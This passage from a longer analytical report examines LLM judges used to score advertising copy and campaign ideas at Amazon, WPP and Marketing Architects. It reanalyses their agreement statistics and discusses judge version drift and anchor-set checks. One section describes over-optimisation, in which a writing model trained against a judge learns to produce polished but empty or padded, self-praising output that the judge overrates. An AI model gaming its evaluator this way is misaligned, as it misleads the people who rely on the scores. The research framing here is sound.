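Springboards also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells agencies a platform for generating ideas, and Bhat and colleagues recommend that agencies look for variety instead of chasing the top-ranked model. They measured variety by having each model answer every brief ten times and calculating how far apart the answers were in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most varied, though practitioners ranked it low on Ideas. Votes on single pairs can't measure variety across a model's answers, so this test adds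 information. In April 2026 Springboards launched Flint, a model trained to give more varied answers. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent analysis of the votes, though it doesn't make them wrong. Without recruiting new voters, a team with the raw data could work out how often practitioners agreed with one another and how often each judge agreed with them.

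## Model judges in use at advertising firms

Amazon uses a model judge it built to screen search adverts, the advertising group WPP uses one to score campaign ideas, and the American television agency Marketing Architects uses one to rate scripts. All three have published figures intended to show that their judges match human judgements, and they stand to gain if managers or clients believe those figures. Separately, university researchers have tested eight model judges on adverts inside chatbot answers.

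### Screening search adverts at Amazon

Amazon advertises on search engines under far too many keywords for copywriters to handle one at a time. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes MarketingFM, a system that looks up the products on sale for a keyword and uses a version of Claude to write 12 headlines and three descriptions. Relevance matters more than imagination in these adverts. Headlines have to stay under 30 characters, and "too creative" is one of the official reasons for rejecting one. A typical mistake is to misread the keyword. For "Stanley Cup", a model wrote about ice hockey when shoppers wanted a fashionable water bottle.

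Human reviewers, following guidelines from Amazon's marketers, judged 150,000 headlines and descriptions and rejected 2.79% of them, nearly half for irrelevance. To reduce this work, Liu and colleagues built an automatic screen. A program first rejects copy that breaks fixed rules, such as a ban on the word "discounts". A model judge then scores the rest from 0 to 5 for relevance and for being neither too vague nor too specific, and rejects anything below a threshold. The screen costs 1/200 as much as the human reviewers.

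To show that the screen works, Liu and colleagues report that it agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the copy. Their other figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Screen accepts | Screen rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 88.31% | 8.90% | 97.21% |
| Reviewers reject | 1.53% | 1.26% | 2.79% |
| Total | 89.84% | 10.16% | 100% |

A screen that accepted everything would have agreed with the reviewers 97.21% of the time. For the actual screen, chance agreement is 0.9721 × 0.8984 + 0.0279 × 0.1016 = 0.876, so kappa is only (0.896 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = 0.16. The actual screen accepted 1.53 / 2.79 = 55% of the copy that the reviewers rejected.

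The screen still does better than chance. The reviewers also rejected about 12% of the copy it rejected, compared with 2.79% of all copy. But among the 150,000 items, it caught about 1,900 bad ones while rejecting more than 13,000 that the reviewers liked. With the strictest thresholds that Liu and colleagues tried, it missed 35% of the bad copy instead of 55%, but rejected 36% of the good copy.

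The reviewers' decisions may be a poor standard, however. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of them, they found mistakes in 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections. They combine these into an error rate of 3.71% and conclude that the decisions are trustworthy. That rate is misleading for the same reason as the 89.57%. Acceptances are so common that 3% of them is 2.9% of all the copy, more than the reviewers rejected in total. By these figures, about 4.9% of the copy was unacceptable, and the reviewers caught only about 40% of it.

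So the screen may be better than it looks. Up to a third of the copy that it alone rejected could be bad copy that the reviewers had let through. Rechecking a few hundred of those items would settle the matter, and would be more useful than another agreement figure from the same reviewers. (The company also has a method for updating the judge's criteria over time.)

### Live tests of the adverts

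Liu and colleagues also ran the adverts on a search engine against the company's usual templates, such as "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the keyword. In the larger test, on 10,000 keywords, the new adverts got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on computers. The search engine also showed them more often, by 8% on phones and 12% on computers. The share of viewers who clicked rose by only 0.04 percentage points on phones and 0.24 on computers, and both increases could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues claim "up to 9% higher click-through rates" in their summary, but the 9% seems to be the rise in the number of clicks.

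An earlier test on 3,000 keywords found a larger rise in the click rate on phones (1.21 percentage points), but it was not quite statistically significant.

These are good results for the system that writes the adverts, but they are little evidence of how well the judge works. To test the judge, Amazon would have to run some adverts that only the screen had approved and others that only the reviewers had approved. It could also run a sample of harmless adverts that the screen rejected, to see whether they do worse.

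### WPP's scores for campaign ideas

WPP's Creativity Evaluation Agent judges work that is much closer to the Marlow brief. A user submits a campaign idea, and separate model judges score it under six frameworks, each with its own definition of creativity. Another model can challenge a score, and yet another can revise it. WPP Research's *Evaluating the creativity of AI systems* says the whole process takes 15 to 25 seconds.

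One framework, the WPP score, rates ideas from 0 to 12. It adds up marks for how sharply the idea frames the business problem, how boldly it breaks with convention, how well it suits the brand and audience, and how much growth and emotion it should produce. To test the model judges, WPP's creative staff agreed on scores for 20 campaign ideas. WPP chose Gemini 3, which differed from the staff's scores by 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5.

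WPP doesn't report how much the staff's scores varied across the 20 ideas, so it's hard to judge how good an error of 0.7 on a 12-point scale is. If the staff gave ten ideas a 6.0 and ten a 7.4, a judge that gave every idea 6.7 would also have an error of 0.7, without distinguishing good ideas from bad ones. If the staff's scores were spread evenly from 2 to 10, giving every idea 6.7 would produce an error of about 2 points, and an error of 0.7 would be impressive.

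The judge's average error is also large compared with the differences it has to detect. In a case study for a furniture company, GPT-5 proposed turning tidying up into a video game with clutter as the "boss", and WPP's own system proposed storage for a child's imaginary worlds. GPT-5's idea led by about 0.35 points on the 12-point scale, half that error. All four ideas scored within about a point of one another.

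WPP Research's technical account, *Creativity evaluation pod*, describes the examples used to set the judge's standards. For the WPP score, the judge was given six campaign ideas that creative professionals had scored between 2020 and 2023, and the model that checks its work was given ten more. It is unclear from the account whether any of these 16 were also among the 20 test ideas. If some were, the test included ideas whose scores the models had already been given.

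WPP had no human scores for two other frameworks. One covers usefulness, originality and surprise, and the other covers whether an idea is unique, unexpected and unforgettable. WPP gave Gemini the definitions along with 11 popular and 11 unpopular stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and used Gemini's scores as "ground truth". Gemini also wrote the examples for another framework, which rewards the number, variety and detail of ideas, using tasks such as listing uses for a plastic bottle. WPP compares ideas by a total made up of these three frameworks and the WPP score, so for three-quarters of the total, the judge is mostly learning from scores and examples it produced itself.

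The Creative Strategist prompt in *Creativity Benchmark* also contains the words "unique, unexpected and unforgettable", and judgments made with that prompt agreed only weakly to moderately with the practitioners' rankings. WPP's judge may do better because it is newer and is given examples, but its three-word framework has not itself been tested against human judgments.

### A tournament with a Gemini judge

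WPP then used the judge to rank five systems: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and its own Creative Brain, which has Gemini 3 develop an idea in several steps. Each system wrote three ideas for each of 14 brands. The judge scored every idea separately, and a program counted the higher score in each pair as a win. WPP calls this a tournament of 210 matches, but 210 is the number of ideas, and 10 pairs of systems, 14 brands and three rounds make 420 matches.

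The program turned the wins into ratings with Glicko-2, a system from competitive chess that also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

| Framework | Creative Brain | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPP score | 1889 | 1858 | 1529 | 1169 | 962 |
| Usefulness, originality, surprise | 2006 | 1657 | 1283 | 1567 | 1009 |
| Unique, unexpected, unforgettable | 2028 | 1653 | 1377 | 1441 | 958 |
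| Number, variety and detail | 1651 | 1895 | 1583 | 1358 | 1285 |
| All four together | 1927 | 1940 | 1378 | 1216 | 861 |

Creative Brain came first on three of the four frameworks. It led GPT-5 by 31 points on the WPP score, the only framework that WPP checked against people, but each of those two ratings has an uncertainty of about 90, so the two are effectively tied. Creative Brain won clearly, by 349 and 375 points, on the two frameworks for which Gemini scored the examples. Gemini 3 on its own also did better on those two, rising above Claude.

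One would expect that if the judge's standard of originality matched Gemini's. But a simple preference for Gemini's writing can't explain everything, because Gemini 3 on its own came fourth on the WPP score and GPT-5 narrowly came first overall. It also can't explain why Creative Brain beat Gemini 3 by 720 points on the WPP score, since the same model wrote both sets of ideas. Creative Brain's extra steps may have produced better ideas, or just longer and more detailed ones.

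The choice of frameworks also affects the ranking. In the furniture case study, Gemini 3 presented parents and children as rival powers negotiating a treaty, with shelves and storage boxes as the terms. The judge gave this the highest mark for being unexpected but marked it down heavily for variety because it was a single concept in a single format, though many creative directors would say that a campaign ought to be a single concept. It came last of the four, but would have come third without the framework for number, variety and detail.

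WPP acknowledges that relying on one judge model could favour some competitors. It could easily check for this by having Claude rescore the 210 ideas, since Claude's calibration error was only slightly larger than that of the model it used. WPP should also ask people outside the company to judge a sample of the ideas, because no person judged the tournament.

WPP has two commercial interests in the outcome. It offers Creative Brain through its own marketing platform, and it is closely tied to Google, which makes the judge. WPP (2025) announced a five-year partnership with Google that includes a commitment to spend $400 million on Google's technology, and WPP's *Empowering the next creative frontier with AI research* describes their joint research programme.

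### Twenty television scripts

Marketing Architects (2026) announced its study in August along with a new tool that gives the agency's writers early feedback on their scripts. The agency also has an older AI product that tests scripts before they air, so it benefits if clients trust a model's judgement.

The human standard came from 500 professionals with at least five years' experience, half marketers and half agency creatives, who used sliding scales to rate 20 television scripts on seven criteria, including originality, surprise, brand fit and coherence. An AI rated the same scripts on the same criteria. According to the Marketing Architects newsletter *AI gets creative*, the two sets of ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on average. The fullest account is the Marketing Architects podcast *Does AI Have Taste?* (2026), in which the strategist Catrina McAuliffe says the scores were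 this close "across virtually all dimensions averaged out across the board".

None of these accounts gives the length of the scale, and a difference of 0.2 points is bigger on a 5-point scale than on a 100-point one. McAuliffe's wording also suggests that the agency averaged the ratings over all 20 scripts before comparing them. In that case, the result shows only that the AI was about as generous as the professionals. The copywriter and the tea buyer in the earlier example were also equally generous, but they ranked five models in opposite orders.

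Even a small gap on each script wouldn't show that the two rankings match. Averaging 500 people's ratings brings the scripts' scores closer together, because people disagree about which scripts are good. Suppose the professionals give three tea scripts average scores of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and the AI gives them 3.3, 3.2 and 3.1. The average gap is 0.13 points, well within the agency's figure, but the AI ranks the scripts in the opposite order.

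An average can also hide large disagreements about a few scripts. The AI and the professionals differed most on two or three unusually bold ones. For example, if the gap were 0.1 points on 17 ordinary scripts and 0.7 on three bold ones, the average gap would be (17 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7) / 20 = 0.19. McAuliffe says the AI was neither consistently harsher nor consistently kinder to the bold scripts. This is some evidence against the common worry that AI always prefers safe work, though two or three scripts are too few to settle the question. If McAuliffe is right, opposite errors could also have cancelled out in the averages.

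McAuliffe found a bigger difference between men and women than between men and the AI. Women were harsher critics, so this may again be a difference in generosity rather than taste. The difference between professions is more informative, because agency creatives gave more weight to craft and storytelling than the marketers or the AI did. The AI may therefore be a better substitute for a marketer than for a copywriter.

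According to the newsletter, the seven criteria do "the heavy lifting", and an AI without them might choose safe ideas. That may be true, but the agency doesn't describe testing the AI without the criteria, and McAuliffe concedes that there isn't necessarily evidence for the claim. She also thinks that AI can't replace discussion among people, especially about bold work, which is a more cautious conclusion than readers might draw from the headline figure.

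The agency could make its case much stronger by publishing the average human and AI scores for each script. Readers could then calculate the rank correlation between them. Splitting the 500 professionals into two random groups and comparing the groups' average scores would show how high a correlation to expect at best.

### Adverts inside chatbot answers

LLMAdBench, the September 2026 study of where to place an advert in a chatbot's answer, comes from university researchers. Its judges compared two versions of an answer with the same advert in different places. This tests whether they can predict how people react to advertising, but not whether they can recognise good copy.

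Ai and colleagues say they recruited 12 students and researchers from universities in the United States, Canada and China, but a table in their paper lists 32 raters for adverts with a sponsorship label and 30 for adverts without one. The raters were not advertising practitioners or a cross-section of customers. They answered six questions about each pair and could choose either version or a tie. The table shows how often model judges gave the same answer as the rater. The middle columns give the average for the eight judges, and the last two give the results for a small Qwen model that Ai and colleagues trained on some of the raters' answers.

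| Question | Eight judges, labelled | Eight judges, unlabelled | Trained judge, labelled | Trained judge, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reads more naturally? | 54% | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| Where is the advert easier to notice? | 49% | 58% | 54% | 70% |
| Which keeps the answer more helpful? | 38% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Which advert would you sooner click? | 37% | 43% | 50% | 46% |
| Which seems more trustworthy? | 48% | 52% | 52% | 57% |
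| Which do you prefer overall? | 52% | 53% | 54% | 59% |

Random guessing among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the judges were close to chance on helpfulness and, for labelled adverts, on clicks. Ties account for some of the errors. When a rater preferred one version, GPT-5.4 chose the same one about 60% of the time, but it recognised fewer than 4% of the ties.

These figures cannot be compared with how often people agree with each other, because only one person answered each question about each pair under each labelling condition. The 18,576 human judgements exactly match 258 conversations multiplied by six pairs, six questions and two labelling conditions. The trained judge's results suggest that the eight judges missed something predictable, especially when the adverts had no label. But Ai and colleagues split the training and test data by conversation, not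 by rater, so the trained judge may partly have learned these particular raters' habits.

The question about clicks matters most to an advertiser, and the judges disagreed about it even with one another (average kappa 0.14). People usually said they would click the advert in the version they preferred overall (75% without a label and 79% with one). Llama 4 Maverick's two answers matched about 15% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearly always matched. Llama's answers may reflect an assumption that people click on whatever interrupts them. But the raters only said what they would click, and real clicks might be closer to Llama's answers.

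Combining the judges didn't help. A majority vote of all eight matched the raters 47.9% of the time with labels and 50.4% without, almost the same as the best single judge.

### Screening out bad copy and picking the best idea

Amazon needs its judge to screen out bad copy, while WPP's is meant to help find the best idea. A judge can do one of these jobs well and the other poorly.

The useful measures of a screening judge are the share of bad copy it accepts and the share of good copy it rejects. How much each matters depends on the work. A wrongly rejected search headline matters little to Amazon, because the system can write another. If the Marlow manager screens 20 campaign ideas and the judge rejects Four O'Clock for being odd, she may lose the only idea worth running. The judge may also be most likely to reject bold ideas, since Amazon's reviewers could reject copy as too creative, and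 the AI and the professionals in the television study disagreed most about bold scripts. With only 20 ideas, she can check the rejected ones in a few minutes. Reading the accepted ones too would catch any bad ideas the judge missed, but it would make the screening largely unnecessary.

To select ideas, a judge has to rank those that answer the same brief. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a judge's overall correlation with reference scores can be a misleading measure of this ability. Across answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts, the correlation was 0.47. But when the judge had to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved. The correlation within a prompt was only 0.27, because much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts,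 which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose scores and true quality follow bell curves and correlate at r among ideas for the same brief. An idea that scores one standard deviation above the mean is then expected to be r standard deviations better than the mean. The highest of four scores is typically 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge's pick should be 1.03 × r standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 1.03 for a perfect judge. The judge therefore achieves a share r of the possible gain, or 27% in this case. Landesberg's 21% is a little lower, probably because the judge scored the two answers equally in 67% of pairs and so often had no basis for choosing.

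WPP's error of 0.7 points has the same weakness if its 20 test ideas answered different briefs. WPP scores each idea separately so that presentation order can't affect the result, and allows decimal scores, which should reduce ties. Comparing ideas directly may still work better. In another test, with two answers per prompt, Landesberg's judge achieved 61% of the possible gain when it compared the answers and 21% when it scored them separately. The manager could have her judge compare ideas in both orders, then check how often its top choice for a brief is also the copywriters' top choice.

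## Four kinds of drift

Suppose a model judge agrees with the Marlow manager's copywriters on 62% of pairs, down from 70% a year ago. This is drift, because something has changed. If agreement had also been 62% a year ago, the judge would instead have a standing bias, like those described earlier.

Researchers often use "drift" for both a gap between judges and a change over time. Bhat and colleagues warn that model judges can "drift from expert preferences", but they compared the two only once, so they found a gap rather than a change. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "meta-evaluation drift" for model judges that agree with one another while disagreeing with people, which could be true from the first day.

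A real fall in agreement has at least four possible causes. The provider may have replaced the model behind the judge, the copywriters may have changed their criteria as they read, tastes in advertising may have changed, or the model that writes the ideas may have learned to produce what the judge overrates.

### A new model behind the judge

The manager's program usually requests a judge by name from a provider's servers. If the provider puts a new version behind that name, the verdicts can change even if the prompt stays the same. Versions don't last long. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models as reviewers of conference papers.

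*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five older models with their successors. The average mark rose in two cases and fell in three, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest change was the drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, even though the correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. If the Marlow manager had set a pass mark using the older version, the newer one would reject many more ideas, and she wouldn't discover the problem by checking the correlation.

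Newer judges aren't reliably stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score research proposals, then looked at which proposals made the top 30%. They also had each version score the proposals twice, to measure how much the selection changes without an update. The last column shows how much more it changed between versions.

| Update | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Beyond re-run noise |
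|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral would therefore have happened anyway. Gemma's update changed the selection the most, although it barely changed the average.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults. Qwen's new version mainly changed the scale of its scores, which a manager could correct by adjusting them. Gemma's new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version had, so no single adjustment could restore the old order, and the manager would have to judge everything again. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one, so a manager reading the comments might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and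 Yang advise against using a judge in that state. But the same version could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code, and rewording the prompt partly restored its range on proposals, so a manager has to test an update on her own kind of text.

A change can also be an improvement. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma were much better than the old ones at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's models.

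### Graders who change their criteria

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. Most graded GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out well-known people and things in tweets.

Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met faults they hadn't foreseen, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. Trying to be consistent also caused trouble, as when one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match earlier grades.

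The same could happen at Marlow. The manager might start by requiring ideas to depend on something particular to tea. After reading 50 that would suit coffee equally well, she might begin to accept any that mention a teapot. The study had only nine volunteers, working for up to 40 minutes, so it shows that criteria can change quickly but not how common such changes are.

Later work has followed graders for longer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers still disagreed after three rounds, and tended to reward dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. The nearest evidence on expert judgement of ideas is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), in which 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written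 idea, and the researchers were not told beforehand that it would be repeated.

The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance (p = 0.12). Individual scores moved much more, in both directions, and reliability between rounds was only 0.59. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change detectably. Despite the title, these results are better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards moved in one direction.

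Zhang and colleagues also tuned a model judge to the first-round ratings and used it to select ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first. After they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They conclude that tuning to one round of ratings gives only a temporary benefit. But the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a lasting gain. People may also have liked the repeated idea more the second time because it was familiar, in which case the subtraction was too large.

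### Taste and fashion

Criteria drift happens to people who grade, but taste can also change among people who have never graded anything. Suppose Marlow's buyers find The Other Cup touching this year. If every tea, coffee and biscuit brand then runs true stories of kind neighbours, the buyers may find the same idea stale next year, even though its wording hasn't changed.

Clichés form this way. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked a model to look for clichés in literary passages, and defined them in the instructions as phrases that had lost their impact "through overuse". Language models could make clichés form faster, since many firms ask the same few models for ideas.

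No study seems to have directly measured whether readers tire of AI style. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared trained writers with general readers, but only at one point in time. To measure a change, researchers would have to show the same passages to similar groups of readers every year. The changing slogans of creative writing programmes suggest that tastes in literary craft can shift over decades, but they are little help in estimating how quickly customers tire of a tea advert.

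Advertising standards can also change for reasons unrelated to the craft. Liu and colleagues mention greater scrutiny of politically sensitive adverts and growing public concern about product safety, which could call for stricter checks on accuracy.

### Writing to please the judge

Developers can train a writing model by having a judge score many of its texts and adjusting the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. If the judge overrates a feature of the writing, the model will learn to produce more of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising but people eventually find the writing worse.

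*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, one of them rare. The table applies the idea to Marlow with invented numbers. The judge's score is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × polish.

| Kind of idea | Share of output | Quality | Polish | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary | 49% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
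| Polished but empty | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The judge's score correlates with quality at 0.93 across the model's usual output, so the judge would do well in almost any test. Suppose the manager generates several ideas and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Ideas generated | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

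The judge helps a lot when it chooses among four ideas, but among 50 there is a 64% chance that at least one is polished but empty, and the judge will pick it. Training has a similar effect because it makes such ideas more common. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in 2023 both when they trained a model and when they only picked the best of many outputs. They used a stronger scoring model to measure true quality.

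In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing model trained against a judge that gave single scores wrote texts 45% longer than one trained against a judge that reasoned about them. The first model also added about seven times as much praise or justification of its own work. The models' training methods also differed, so the judges may not account for the whole difference.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a small model achieved "excellence" rates of between 92% and 97% on three measures after training against a model judge, whose prompt the researchers had improved by pitting a generator against a detector. Zhang and Yang also had models revise proposals over six rounds in response to a judge, and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge, though a few rounds of revision apply much less pressure than training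 does. *EPC* (2026) notes that even a well-calibrated judge can still shape the habits of a system that keeps adapting to its feedback.

### Checking the judge with an anchor set

The manager can check whether the judge has changed by keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts with known expert verdicts. She stores 200 pairs of ideas with her copywriters' choices and has the judge compare each pair again after every update.

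Suppose the old version matched the copywriters on 140 pairs (70%) and the new one matches them on 124 (62%). The two versions agree on most of the pairs, which say nothing about which version is better. The test depends only on the pairs where the verdict changed:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 110 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 46 |

If the update had made the judge neither better nor worse, the 44 changed verdicts should split roughly evenly between those that turned wrong and those that turned right. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

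(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 = 5.8

A value this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the fall is probably real. A test that treated the two percentages as coming from different sets of pairs would give p = 0.09 and might lead her to dismiss the fall. With only 50 pairs and the same proportions, the value would be 1.5 (p = 0.23). Even with 200, she would miss a true fall of this size about a third of the time.

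Some verdicts would have changed even without an update. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when two neighbouring versions of Claude Sonnet repeated the same comparisons, one changed 5% of its verdicts and the other 15%. On 200 pairs, that is about 10 or 30 changes. Such noise should change as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it doesn't bias McNemar's test, but it makes a real fall in accuracy harder to detect.

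Scores can reveal a change in strictness with fewer texts. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to catch four of the five changes. The smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If the manager ran 12 independent tests a year and reacted to any p-value below 0.05, she would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of retesting after every new score and found false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

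Li's alternative bets repeatedly that the judge has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the initial stake ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten, however often anyone checks it. With 200 anchors, this method detected a real change of judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, with false alarms in about 3% of runs. With 50 anchors that the judge re-scored less often, it detected only 7% of real changes. The manager could keep using McNemar's test if she runs it only when she switches versions.

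The anchors also help her interpret a drop in the judge's average score for new ideas, which could mean either that the writing model has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. The writing model can't affect the 200 stored anchor pairs, so any change in the judge's verdicts on them has to come from the judge.

She should keep the set private, because a new version may have been trained on published texts. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model recognised 29% of the research proposals and the older one recognised 12%.

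### What the anchor set misses

Suppose the manager keeps the old version of the judge, and it still matches the stored verdicts on 140 of the 200 pairs. But the copywriters have tired of heart-warming stories, and when they judge the pairs again, they reverse 40 of their choices. The judge had matched the original choice on 32 of those 40 pairs and not on the other eight, so it now matches the copywriters on 140 − 32 + 8 = 116 pairs, or 58%. The anchor check still gives 70% because it compares the unchanged judge with the copywriters' old verdicts.

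The same problem can make a good update look bad. If the copywriters have changed their minds on 20 of the 30 pairs where the new version "turned wrong", the new version is right about those 20. McNemar's test shows that the judge has moved away from the stored verdicts, but that is a fault only if the copywriters still agree with those verdicts. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends refreshing the anchors periodically.

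An anchor set also can't reveal when a writing model has learned to exploit the judge's preferences, since its new methods don't appear in the old pairs. To tell the four causes apart, the manager needs people to rejudge some old pairs and judge some new ones.

| Cause | Judge repeats old pairs | People repeat old pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Verdicts change | No change | Agreement may rise or fall |
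| Graders changed their criteria | No change | Returning graders change, newcomers don't | Agreement falls with returning graders |
| Taste moved | No change | Newcomers also differ from the old verdicts | Agreement falls with everyone |
| Writing model learned the judge's tastes | No change | No change | Agreement falls on that model's ideas |

"No change" here means no more change than the usual noise, which can be considerable. If copywriters normally reverse 15% of their choices, 30 reversals in 200 would count as "no change". Several causes can also operate at once.

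### Fixed versions and fresh verdicts

The simplest protection against an unannounced replacement is to request a fixed version of the judge and record which version produced each verdict. This works only while the provider still offers that version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through his study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model.

When the manager has to switch versions, she can first run both on the anchor set. If only the scale has moved, she can adjust the scores. Adjusting Sunkavalli's marks with 100 human-marked essays removed, on average, almost all of the apparent 133-point decline. But across all 12 judges, a simple correction to the average only reduced the typical error on an essay from 191 points to 160, because the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays. In Zhang and Yang's test of an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, adjusting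 the scores reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%.

If the order has changed, she needs to rescore the old work with the new version before comparing it with new work. Otherwise an idea from March might lose to one from October only because different versions scored them.

Neither remedy helps when taste has changed or a writing model has learned to exploit the judge. Those cases need new human verdicts on current ideas. The manager could ask her copywriters for these every quarter, mix in a few old pairs, and include people who haven't graded before. If her writing model is still in training, its developer should never train it on these verdicts, or it may learn to exploit them too.

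### Amazon's method for revising criteria

Fresh verdicts show that a judge is out of date, but somebody still has to rewrite its instructions. AutoEval-Update, which Liu and colleagues designed for Amazon's search adverts, gives part of that job to a second model, the critic:

1. The system selects a sample of adverts, for example those for 1,000 of a day's 20 million keywords.
2. The model judge and human reviewers each judge the sample.
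3. The critic compares their verdicts, looks for causes of disagreement, such as an ambiguous criterion, and proposes new criteria.
4. The judge uses the revised prompt in the next round. The rounds stop when agreement is high enough or no longer improves.
5. An expert checks the final version before the company uses it.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the sample. With the original prompt, the judge got 68.4% of verdicts right. Choosing adverts at random raised this to 70.7%, and choosing those the judge was least sure about raised it to 72.7%. A deliberately varied sample gave 66.9%, which is lower than with the original prompt, although they report that all three methods improved on it.

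These differences are small. The published error rates are all multiples of 1/174, which suggests a test set of 174 adverts. If so, the best method got only about six more verdicts right than the original prompt, which could be due to chance.

The critic was much worse at deciding how high an advert had to score to pass. Accuracy was 51.7% with its own thresholds and 66.7% to 71.3% with thresholds that experts suggested. Liu and colleagues conclude that people still need to set the thresholds.

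The trial also used old human verdicts, so it didn't test whether the method can follow a changing standard. It showed at most that a critic can bring a prompt somewhat closer to a fixed set of verdicts. To test the method on a changing standard, Amazon could run it before and after revising its advertising policy and count the rounds the judge needs to adjust.

### Learning or losing the standard

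A system that revises its criteria to match people's latest verdicts will pick up their mistakes as well as their discoveries. But never revising the criteria assumes that somebody wrote the right ones before reading any of the work. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle. They compare grading to a court of law, where new cases keep testing what a rule means. One of their participants said it was "hard to know until you see it".

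Some changes are clearly improvements. If the manager reads several ideas that depend on real people's stories and adds a rule about getting their consent, she has noticed a requirement that existed all along. It is less clear whether her standards improve when she starts approving ideas because they mention a teapot. She may have realised that her rule was unrealistic, or she may have given in after reading so many of the writing model's ideas.

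She can find out by applying the old rule to campaigns she already considers excellent. If many of them would also suit coffee, the rule was too strict, and relaxing it counts as learning. If nearly all of them depend on something specific to tea, she has lowered the standard to suit what the model can produce. A copywriter who hasn't read the 50 ideas could do the same check without her fatigue.

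Changes in taste need a different test, because a campaign that was excellent five years ago may not be now. Whether the judge's scores should change depends on whose taste it is supposed to follow. If Marlow's buyers have tired of heart-warming stories, a judge that stands in for them should give such stories lower scores. But if only the copywriters have tired of them, a judge that follows the copywriters will reject ideas the buyers would still enjoy.

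Whatever she decides, the manager should keep the old criteria and have the judge apply both versions to the same ideas for a while. If the pass rate rises from 20% to 35% under the new criteria but stays at 20% under the old ones, the ideas haven't improved.

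## What each judge costs, and how to combine them

A trained writer's verdict costs roughly a thousand times as much as a model judge's. The Marlow manager could therefore have a model judge everything and pay copywriters to check a sample, but how much this saves depends on what she has to decide.

### What 1,000 pairs cost

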